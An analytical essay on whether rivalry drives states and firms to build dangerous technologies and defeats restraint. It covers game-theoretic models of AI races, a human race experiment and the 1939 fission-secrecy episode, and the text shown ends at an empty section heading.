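# Competition, power and restraint in the development of dangerous technologies

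## What does the claim say, and what would test it?

States and companies sometimes build technologies that their own leaders call dangerous. The usual explanation is competition: a rival would build the technology anyway and would then be the only one to have it. People gave this reason for the atomic bomb and now give it for artificial intelligence (AI). If a rival will continue any work that one side stops, then the scruples of individual scientists, and the pauses that groups of them agree on, change very little.

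Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that the company had paused work on its most capable models that September. They wrote that the pause had hurt OpenAI's competitive position, and that the company had paused without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cited this harm as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without falling behind competitors. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control. They also think it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they credit competition with driving progress.

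It is tempting to read the whole argument off a case like this. But the case mixes three claims, and they need different evidence.

### Speed, safety and restraint

The speed claim is that rivalry leads people to build a technology sooner than they would have without a rival, or to build one they would otherwise not have built at all. The safety claim is that rivalry makes the technology more dangerous, because the other side advances while a developer spends time and money on precautions. The restraint claim is that people, firms or states that decline to build something they could build, or that delay or limit it, either cannot keep this up or do not change the outcome. In all three claims, rivalry means that one actor sees another's gain in capability as a loss or a threat.

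The claims about speed and safety are the easiest to confuse. Two firms in a hurry may both skip tests, but they may also compete on reliability if customers punish failures, and a secret state programme with no competitor can be careless. *To regulate or not* (2019) combines the two claims in a formal model of a race for AI supremacy, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population of developers. A safe developer gives up some of its earnings and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one keeps them and moves faster, though a disaster may wipe out its gains. The model assumes this trade-off between speed and safety, and was built partly because data on such races were lacking. It helps work out when unsafe conduct would spread if precautions slow developers down, but it is not evidence that they do. Opponents of racing rely on the same premise. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and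 Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) takes as a central assumption that a racer gives up some safety for competitive advantage, and cites earlier authors who have argued for this.

Speed and restraint can also vary independently. A rivalry can drive two states to build a weapon in a few years while a dozen other capable states choose not to. A pause can end even without a rival, because the danger turned out to be smaller than people feared or because funding returned. A pause may also improve safety even if everyone later resumes work at full speed, for example if they spend two months repairing a containment system.

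### Whatever can be built

The most sweeping version of the restraint claim doesn't depend on there being a rival. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in September 2026, Connor Martin sees "a collective fatalism" in the AI industry, the belief that if the technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. He adds that for anyone who accepts this, an indefinite pause is impractical and the only option left is to slow the pace.

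The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave a careful version of the idea in *The Future of Humanity*, which he called the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively stop. Bostrom compares research effort to sand poured into a large box, where the space inside is the set of obtainable capabilities. How the sand is poured affects where it piles up first, but with enough sand the whole box fills.

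This is narrower than the slogan. The conjecture applies only if research continues, so it does not cover a world where research stops, through collapse or by decision. It concerns capabilities rather than particular devices, so a society that never builds one kind of weapon may still get the same effect by another route. It does not specify the order or timing in which capabilities arrive, or whether people will use them. Bostrom also names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so hard to achieve that no amount of effort would ever be enough. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even as other research continues, and so miss a capability that nothing else provides. The conjecture in effect predicts that this kind of permanent, selective restraint will not happen.

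No finite period of history can settle the claim that restraint eventually fails, because a weapon that every government has refrained from building for eighty years might still be built in the eighty-first. History can test a version with a time limit, such as the claim that restraint fails within a few years or within the working life of the people who attempt it.

Bostrom's reasoning also does not depend on rivalry. He argues that capabilities are eventually reached because general progress in instruments and understanding makes even a neglected route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. So the conjecture, if true, would not show that competitors force each other to develop a technology. Nor would it show that delay is pointless, since Bostrom allows that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and institutions that exist by then.

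### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Martin also thinks that the AI companies see their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma". The term comes from game theory, where analysts give each side a numerical payoff for each outcome. When two rivals must each choose whether to build a technology or hold back, they can face two different games, depending on the payoffs.

| What the two sides do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
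|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 4 each |
| One builds alone | 4 for the builder, 1 for the other | 3 for the builder, 1 for the other |
| Both build | 2 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side scores one point more by building than by holding back, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, a side gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If the rival builds, the side gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Both sides therefore build and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Trust doesn't help, because a side that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by building.

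The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's about hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them keep their posts, while any one of them can run off after a hare. Here the best reply to restraint is restraint, and the best reply to building is building. Each pair of matching choices is stable, in that neither side gains by changing alone. What a side should do depends on what it expects. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Then:

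- holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
- building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

The two are equal when *p* is one half. Above 50 per cent, holding back pays. (The same sums for the prisoner's dilemma give 1 + 2*p* and 2 + 2*p*, so that building stays ahead by one at every level of trust.)

The 50 per cent figure depends on the payoffs chosen. If mutual restraint is worth 10 instead of 4, the break-even chance that the rival holds back falls to 12.5 per cent. If mutual restraint stays at 4 but holding back alone is worth −8 instead of 1, the break-even chance rises to about 91 per cent.

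Much of the argument over AI is about which of these adjustments is right. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They say the race would risk war, loss of control over the system and the end of democratic checks at home, so each state should prefer that nobody builds it. Because mutual restraint is so much better than a race, they argue, a state needs only modest confidence in its rival, and verification (checking that the other party keeps its promise) could be far from perfect. The arithmetic supports this as far as it goes. But they also assume that a state counts being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case, which raises the required confidence again. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

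Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, building alone gives 4 to the builder and 0 to the other, and a race gives 2 to each. They argue that victory would be less decisive and a race more dangerous than supporters admit, so they lower the lone builder's payoff to 3 and the race payoff to 1 each. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the one that is best whatever the rival does. That is strictly correct, but building still never does worse than holding back. The two options tie if the rival holds back, and building wins by 1 to 0 if the rival builds. Trusting the rival to hold back becomes a reason to do the same only if the lone builder's payoff falls below 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to put little weight on anything but the order of their numbers,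 but people disagree about that order.

In the game called Deadlock, both sides do better when both go ahead than when both hold back. Players faced this game in each round of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where they chose between safe and unsafe development. Two unsafe players got 2 each, two safe players got 1 each, and in a mixed pair the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Over the whole race, the game became a dilemma only in the versions where the private risk that built up from unsafe choices could reach 60 or 90 per cent. A government in Deadlock would build a weapon even if its rival promised not to, because it wants the weapon.

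Martin himself says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down alone without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. That is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, where such an assurance would be another opportunity to pull ahead. OpenAI's request for common standards fits either game, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also gain from a rule that binds them both. A company that intended to race would also have good reason to say it would slow down if others did, if saying so might persuade them to wait.

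The difference between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt matters in practice because the stag hunt is easier to solve. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt. A repeated prisoner's dilemma can resemble a stag hunt, because a side that expects to meet its rival again may lose more from future mistrust than it gains by cheating once. The paper leaves open whether an AI race will produce a collective action problem at all.

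### What would count as evidence

Rivals' statements fit several games, so their actions are a better guide. One test is whether work slowed after a competitor was defeated or withdrew, as it should have if fear of that competitor drove the project. If the work continued, as it did on the atomic bomb after Germany's surrender, something else was driving it by then, such as money already spent, a new use for the weapon, or a new enemy. This test is better at showing what sustained a project than what started it.

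One test is whether actors who could have built a dangerous technology chose not to, but not building something isn't always restraint. A state with neither uranium nor physicists shows no restraint by not having a nuclear bomb, and an actor can also fail to build for reasons unrelated to caution. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas collects examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Inventors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them, and bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons. Neither case is much evidence of whether a fearful actor can hold back under pressure. Evidence of that would have to show that the actor could have built the technology, knew it could, and decided against it.

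The evidence from an announced pause depends on how long it lasted, whether rivals matched it and what ended it. Its length has to be judged against the pace of the field, since six months is a long time in a field that changes every year and very little for a weapon that takes twenty years to develop. If rivals used the pause to get ahead, that looks like a prisoner's dilemma; if they paused too, it looks like a stag hunt, or at least a dilemma that the parties expected to repeat. Rivals may also have failed to match the pause because they didn't believe in it, or were too far behind for it to matter. The reason it ended is often the most informative part. A pause that broke because a competitor was pulling away supports the restraint claim, but one that ended because its safety work was finished does not, however short it was.

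None of this tests the safety claim directly. A direct test would compare precautions and accidents under strong and weak competition, with the technology as similar as possible.

The historical record is lopsided. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argues that people remember new weapons and broken arms treaties, but pay little attention to technologies that were proposed but never built. For example, Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, with some 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima weapon, but it was never built. Historians can only count the abandoned projects that left documents, so they probably count too few. They may also dismiss the ones they find by arguing that the technology was never viable and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

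Elsewhere Maas counts about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says that many need much further analysis. They need it because someone looking for restraint can find it in almost any abandoned project, which creates the opposite bias, toward overcounting restraint. One of his examples is the early electric car. He says it lost out to petrol because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring, but poor batteries would explain it at least as well. Maas accepts that some actors stopped because they thought a technology unworkable or too expensive, and he attributes only a few of the decisions to worries about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure.

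*No True Scotland*, published under the name criticalmaas, objects to rules of evidence that make a theory impossible to refute, such as dismissing every society that took an unusual technological path as not a technological civilisation. It proposes including the unusual cases and weighing each on its own terms. That seems right, provided the standards are equally strict for evidence on both sides. An unbuilt weapon counts as restraint only if the people who passed it up thought they could have had it, and a finished weapon counts as a failure of restraint only if somebody had seriously tried to hold it back.

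## How can rivals who all fear a technology still race to build it?

A government may build a weapon it fears because it is afraid of what a rival would do with the same weapon, or because it wants the power for itself. Many leaders have both motives, and either can produce the same laboratories and secrecy. But a government driven by fear would stop if it could be shown that its rival had stopped, while one that wanted power would use the chance to get further ahead.

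### Fear and ambition

Fear alone can start an arms race between states that would all rather live in peace. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. Geography and technology affect both conditions, which combine to give four possible situations.

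| | Weapons for attack and defence look alike | Weapons for attack and defence look different |
|---|---|---|
| Attack is easier | Peaceful states threaten each other just by arming; the most dangerous case | Peaceful states can recognise each other, but an aggressor has the advantage |
| Defence is easier | States alarm each other, but can usually all be safe at once | A state can protect itself without threatening anyone; the safest case |

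A technology still in the laboratory is hard to place in this table, because nobody knows yet what it will do best. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe give the example of an automated system that can locate another country's nuclear weapons. A state might want one only to watch for an attack. But the same system would help it destroy those weapons before the other country could use them, and in a crisis that country might launch them while it still could.

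*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) argues that it is hard for peaceful states to end a race by proving that they are peaceful. When defence is easier than attack, every state buys defensive weapons, including states that are waiting for a chance to attack, so buying them does not show that a state is peaceful. A state then has to make large concessions before its rivals learn anything about its motives. Montgomery thinks a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when others can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. If he is right, states find it harder to learn about each other under the conditions that make them safest. His cases are the naval race between Britain and Germany, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms control policies.

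How far states can reassure each other also depends on what they want, and realists, who explain world politics by states' concern with power and security, disagree about that. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), held that states mostly want to keep their position, partly because a state that reaches for much more frightens others into uniting against it. Jervis and Charles Glaser also think that states seek enough security rather than as much power as they can get, and Glaser has argued that holding back on weapons is sometimes the best way to be secure. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), thinks that no amount of power is enough. He argues that a state can't be sure what its rivals intend now, let alone in twenty years, so a great power is safest when it is far stronger than everyone else and should take any good chance to get there.

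Mearsheimer's great powers are also afraid, which makes fear and ambition hard to separate as motives. A state that worries about its rival's next government takes little comfort from the present government's promise, even an honest one, so it behaves much as an ambitious state would. Only limits on the rival's capabilities would reassure it. For Waltz's states, evidence of restraint can be enough, as it can in a stag hunt. Rivals find it hard to tell which kind of state they face, because a state that wants a comfortable margin of safety and a state that wants to dominate both begin by building the technology.

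### Refusal under competition

Competition could also spread a technology that some societies refuse, whatever people's motives. Dafoe calls this "military–economic adaptationism" in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Some societies adopt a technology that makes them richer or stronger, and others refuse it. The adopters grow faster, conquer some of the refusers and frighten others into copying them. In the end nearly every surviving society uses the technology, even if most people disliked it at the start and still do.

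Suppose that 95 of 100 equally large countries refuse a technology, while the other five adopt it and grow by 3 per cent a year instead of 1 per cent. After about 150 years the adopters produce half of all output, even though no country has changed its decision. If the adopters grow by 11 per cent a year, they reach half in about 31 years. Both times would be shorter if the adopters conquered other countries or if other countries copied them.

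Dafoe's argument is about long periods like these. He thinks that whether technology seems to shape society or the reverse depends mainly on the scale at which one looks. Over centuries and across many societies, military and economic competition narrows the range of arrangements that survive, while at smaller scales particular people and institutions decide what gets built. So we can infer very little from his argument about whether a company can pause for six months or a government can delay a weapon for a decade.

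The argument also requires the technology to give its users a real advantage. A weapon that mostly harms the side that uses it would be unlikely to spread widely. A technology that might destroy everybody could still spread, because adopters would gain on the rest until the disaster, after which no societies would remain for selection to act on. If all the serious competitors accept a binding rule, none of them falls behind by refusing. The argument is strongest against unilateral refusal, where one society refuses without any promise from the others.

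Even intense pressure doesn't reliably make states adapt. Japan and China both faced stronger Western powers in the nineteenth century. Japan modernised its state under the Meiji emperor, but China under the Qing dynasty did not. Haym and Motin's *Best Practices and Elite Belief* starts its explanation from the point that states differ in how well they can modernise. China suffered for its failure, which fits the claim that states that don't adapt lose ground, but the case fits less well with the idea that threatened states simply copy what works.

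Hoffman raises a related objection in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* Gunpowder weapons came from China, and armies across Eurasia used them skillfully, but by the 1700s Europeans had developed them furthest. Hoffman argues that competition, which historians have credited for this lead, can't explain it. He instead uses a tournament model in which rulers spend on war to win a prize, and how hard they try depends on the prize and on what it costs them to compete. This suggests that the presence of a rival is too crude an explanation even where competition did drive a technology forward.

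### A model of the race

Dafoe's argument explains why a technology spreads, but not why people who know it is dangerous would build it carelessly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how this could happen. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That team's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

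Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, but a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when *e* = 1. A large µ means that skill decides the race and that cutting safety gains a team little.

Now suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams face the same choice, so they settle on the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, there are two effects:

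- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the cut gains it ε*se*/µ.
- If it was going to win anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. That costs it ε/*n*.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which happens at *s* = µ/(*ne*). If this value is above 1, they choose complete safety.

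If µ = 1 and enmity (*e*) = 1, two teams that both start at a safety level of 0.8 will cut safety, because each gains 0.008 and loses 0.005 from a cut of 0.01. They stop at 0.5, where the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and five teams choose a level of 0.4.

Five teams are more dangerous than two because each has less reason to be careful. A team's carelessness does harm only if it wins, and a team in a field of five expects to lose four times out of five. The benefit of cutting safety stays the same, since a given cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ however many teams there are.

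The cuts don't help the teams either. Two teams with *e* = 1 each win half the time whether both are careful or both are careless, but the cuts lower each team's expected payoff from 0.5 under complete safety to 0.25.

The formula should count only competitors with similar chances of winning, because the model assumes that all teams start with equal prospects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries. Most of those programmes had no real chance of being first, but if all of them are counted (*n* = 72) and the other values are set at 1, the model predicts a disaster almost 99 times in 100.

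In the model, fear and ambition both count as enmity, *e*. A team may rate its rival's victory low because it expects the rival to abuse the power, or because it wanted the power itself. Either reason gives the same *e* and the same cuts in safety, but different measures would reduce it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Trust would help with fear, while an ambitious team would probably want a share of the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a contract for sharing the prize, under which a winning firm would give away part of its gains.

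The model doesn't represent time, and teams can't drop out. Given its assumptions, it supports the claim that rivalry makes a technology less safe, but it can't show that rivalry makes the technology arrive sooner. It also can't be used to test whether restraint fails, because some team always builds the AI.

### Why knowing more can be worse

The finding that surprised Armstrong and colleagues concerned information. They solved the model again for teams that know their own capability, and once more for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

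| µ | Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Teams that know no one's capability, not even their own, are never less safe than teams that know only their own or everyone's. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams cut safety most, because they would otherwise lose. The stronger ones expect this and cut somewhat too. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. A team that is 0.1 ahead of a bitter rival, with an enmity of 1, therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.1. If it took any more care, the rival could gain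 by cutting corners and overtaking it.

More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is about 2 per cent with two teams and about 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

"Racing to the Precipice" suggested in 2013 that AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That seems less true now that AI companies publish test scores with each new model. The paper also notes that keeping capabilities secret makes it harder for teams to trust each other, and so to reach any agreement, even though its results might seem to favor secrecy.

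In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that some of this depends on assuming that the best team always wins. In their model of two states, luck also affects who wins, and a state's chance of winning depends on its lead and on a number they call decisiveness. When decisiveness is 1, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time. When it is 50, a state with the same lead wins about 99 per cent. They expect decisiveness to be low where researchers have to search widely for an idea that works, and high where a new technology is the next version of an old one.

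For most values of the other quantities, a more decisive race is at least as dangerous as a less decisive one, because skipping a test gains little when luck will settle the race anyway. States that learn each other's capability compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is safer for both sides to know each other's capability than for each to know only its own, except when the race is highly decisive. The advice to keep rivals ignorant of each other's capability is therefore right only for some races, and it is hard to know beforehand which ones.

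### Shared disaster and a single prize

In all these models a disaster hurts everyone, which might seem a good reason for everyone to be careful. It mostly works the other way. Suppose that in the model by Armstrong and colleagues a failed AI ruined only the team that built it, and that losers got 1 − *e* whatever happened to the winner. The teams would then settle at *s* = 1 − *e* + µ/*n*. Five teams with µ = 1 and enmity at 0.5 would choose a safety level of 0.7, instead of the 0.4 they choose when the disaster is shared. A team that might die of its rival's mistakes gives up less by taking the risk itself. (If enmity is 1 the change makes no difference, because losers get nothing in either case.)

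*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to timing. The paper extends economists' models of when a firm should invest by adding a risk of ruin for everyone that depends on the speed of deployment. It concludes that racing is the only rational strategy even when human survival is at stake, and that competitors always deploy earlier than a planner acting for society as a whole would.

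Whether a rival joins the race depends heavily on how bad it is to lose. Suppose one side will build the technology whatever the other does, with a 30 per cent chance of destroying both. If the second side joins in, the danger rises to 40 per cent, and each side has an even chance of winning if they survive. Let winning be worth 1, and losing or being destroyed worth 0. Staying out is then worth 0 and joining is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the second side joins even though this makes its own destruction more likely. If losing is instead worth 0.8, the average of winning and losing is 0.9, so joining is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Staying out is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which makes it slightly better to let the rival win. With these chances, the second side does better by joining if losing is worth less than 0.75 and by staying out if it is worth more.

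*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that self-interested rivals race when they share a risk of catastrophe, only the winner gets a large prize, and those who come later gain little. It also finds that well-designed legal liability could deter unsafe deployment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) starts from self-interest too, but argues that it could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Since self-interested rivals race in one analysis and may stop in the other, self-interest alone can't explain the difference. The value of second place and the size of the danger are more likely explanations, but nobody has measured either for superintelligence.

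The models also differ on who can cause the disaster. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner can. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser affect safety too, and find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence grows relative to the winner's. Each side then bears the burden of its own precautions while both benefit from them, so both take too few.

### The price of being careful

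Every model so far assumes that safety costs speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* states it as a fact: building human-level AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. That is plausible, but the results depend on how much faster. Suppose that complete safety took half a unit off a team's score instead of a whole one. Five bitter rivals with µ = 1 would then choose a safety level of 0.4 rather than 0.2. If it took off only a fifth of a unit, they would choose complete safety, and the race would do no harm. So research that lets developers take precautions quickly could do as much good as persuading them to like each other. (Whether firms under pressure really do give up safety is a matter for field evidence, which comes later.)

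Making the technology itself safer is less certain to help. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states that gain knowledge over time. In each period, they can wait, build a safer but weaker version, or build a stronger but riskier one. A safety improvement lowers the risk of any given version, but it also makes the riskier versions more attractive. A state that would have waited may now build, so the total risk can rise. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always lower the risk, and states reach that level sooner when their enmity is high. Between mild rivals, a safety discovery must be large to reduce the danger.

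Unlike the teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, these states can wait, which changes who is dangerous. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have a chance, holds off unless it catches up with the leader. A laggard that is very hostile and not far behind cuts corners, and the leader may then deploy early as well, partly to stop the laggard from doing something worse. The risk falls if such a laggard catches up. In the earlier model, a bigger gap always made the leader safer when everyone knew everyone's capability. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a bigger gap can raise or lower the risk, though more enmity never lowers it.

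*To regulate or not* suggests that developers may sometimes all be better off taking the risk. In its main model, a disaster hits only the unsafe developer. Suppose unsafe work goes 1.5 times as fast, and the final prize is far larger than anything developers earn on the way. Two unsafe developers then win prizes 1.5 times as often as two safe ones, which is worth the risk to them if the chance of disaster is below one third. In a population with equal numbers of safe and unsafe developers, unsafe conduct earns more until the risk passes about 78 per cent. So between 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe conduct spreads even though all the developers would do better if they were all safe. A rule requiring safety helps them in this range. Below 33 per cent it makes them worse off, and above 78 per cent they become safe without it. If disasters also hurt the public, as they might with powerful AI, a rule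 becomes worthwhile at a lower risk.

A later model from the same line of research, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), adds a chance that somebody exposes an unsafe developer. Customers then refuse its products, so it earns nothing from them. The risk of exposure makes carelessness less profitable without any agreement between the rivals, as long as outsiders can find out what developers are doing.

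Rivals may also be able to make an agreement that needs no outside enforcer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Each side keeps the bargain because breaking it would leave that side worse off. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. Presumably a close rival has too good a chance of winning to drop out, and a leader far in front has little reason to share its discoveries. Still, the model is a counterexample to the claim that restraint always fails, because the states in it hold back even though they are competitive and self-interested.

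### People in the race game

Models' predictions depend on their assumptions, and people may behave differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is one of the few direct tests of how people behave in such a race. Its main analysis covers 338 people who played online in pairs, each in the role of a company. A safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 units, many times what a single round paid. But a winner that had made unsafe choices could lose everything it had earned, though in the mildest version the risk of this never exceeded 10 per cent.

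The researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance, failed. People chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Their general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people tended to choose unsafe just after their opponent had. For someone who had played safe and was level with the opponent, the odds of choosing unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals. Fear could explain the pattern, but so could simple imitation or annoyance, and the data can't separate them.

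The evidence for the result in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, a player's odds of choosing unsafe next were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This difference was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and not significant in the other. For players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those in front more likely to choose unsafe again. The researchers found all these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment with new players before anyone relies on them.

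Language models are unsuitable as the new players. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), frontier models played the same game and followed more extreme policies than people did.

A repeat would also need a shared setback, like the disaster in most of the models above. In this game the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody could ruin an opponent by being careless. Every player also had an opponent, so a one-player version would be needed to measure how many people, if any, would choose unsafe for the higher pay without a rival.

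## Did rivalry build the atomic and hydrogen bombs over scientists' objections?

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, because they feared a German bomb. In late 1944, Allied investigators found that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. The project continued without a close competitor, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. By contrast, American physicists had worked on the theory of the hydrogen bomb for seven years without much urgency before the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. About five months later, President Truman ordered a major programme to develop the hydrogen bomb, against the advice of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers.

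Scientists objected at several points, but seldom to building the weapons. In 1939 a few tried to keep the discoveries behind the atomic bomb out of print. In 1945 others asked the US government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. Only the government's scientific advisers in 1949 officially recommended against building a weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which no country yet had.

### The secrecy plan of 1939

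Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, was almost alone for more than five years in pursuing the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. If one neutron could make a nucleus release two, those two could act on further nuclei, and the energy released would multiply very quickly. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes how Szilard tried in 1935 to interest British physicists in a pact to share dangerous results only within Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. They also disliked secrecy in science.

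In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that neutrons can split uranium atoms. He took his worry to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Fermi expected a split atom to release too few neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by assuming the danger was real.

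Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris was the only other one doing the crucial experiment. Szilard wrote to him on 2 February that physicists might have to stop publishing, and that a cable would follow if they agreed to. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was working on fission but didn't mention secrecy, so the French learned that they had competition. No cable came, and in March Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

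The Columbia physicists had just found the same result as the French, and Fermi had agreed to delay their papers, although he disagreed with doing so. Once the French published, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. He also thought the Americans could persuade the French to stop publishing by staying silent, because the French would then be sharing their results and getting none in return.

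Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris on 31 March. Physicists would still send papers to the journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it seemed safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists had already promised to back the plan, a rival group in Washington had agreed to hold back further papers, and Niels Bohr went along with it even though he doubted that a bomb was possible or that secrecy would work.

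The French refused, and Joliot-Curie said in his last cable that he favored publishing now. Weart gives several reasons, drawn from their later recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. He and his colleagues didn't expect everyone to obey a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and with it the money to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also expected the private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. The secret seemed to be already out, because an American news release had wrongly credited the Washington group with the French team's discovery.

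On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). A physicist in Britain warned his government, and three scientists in Germany wrote to theirs. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

Rivalry between laboratories over credit and funds wrecked the plan. The French doubted that others would keep quiet, the kind of doubt that makes cooperation fail in a stag hunt. Weart thinks a request from Fermi or Bohr might have seemed more plausible to them, but a request from someone they trusted more would not have changed Joliot-Curie's principles or his belief that the papers would leak.

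### What the censors withheld

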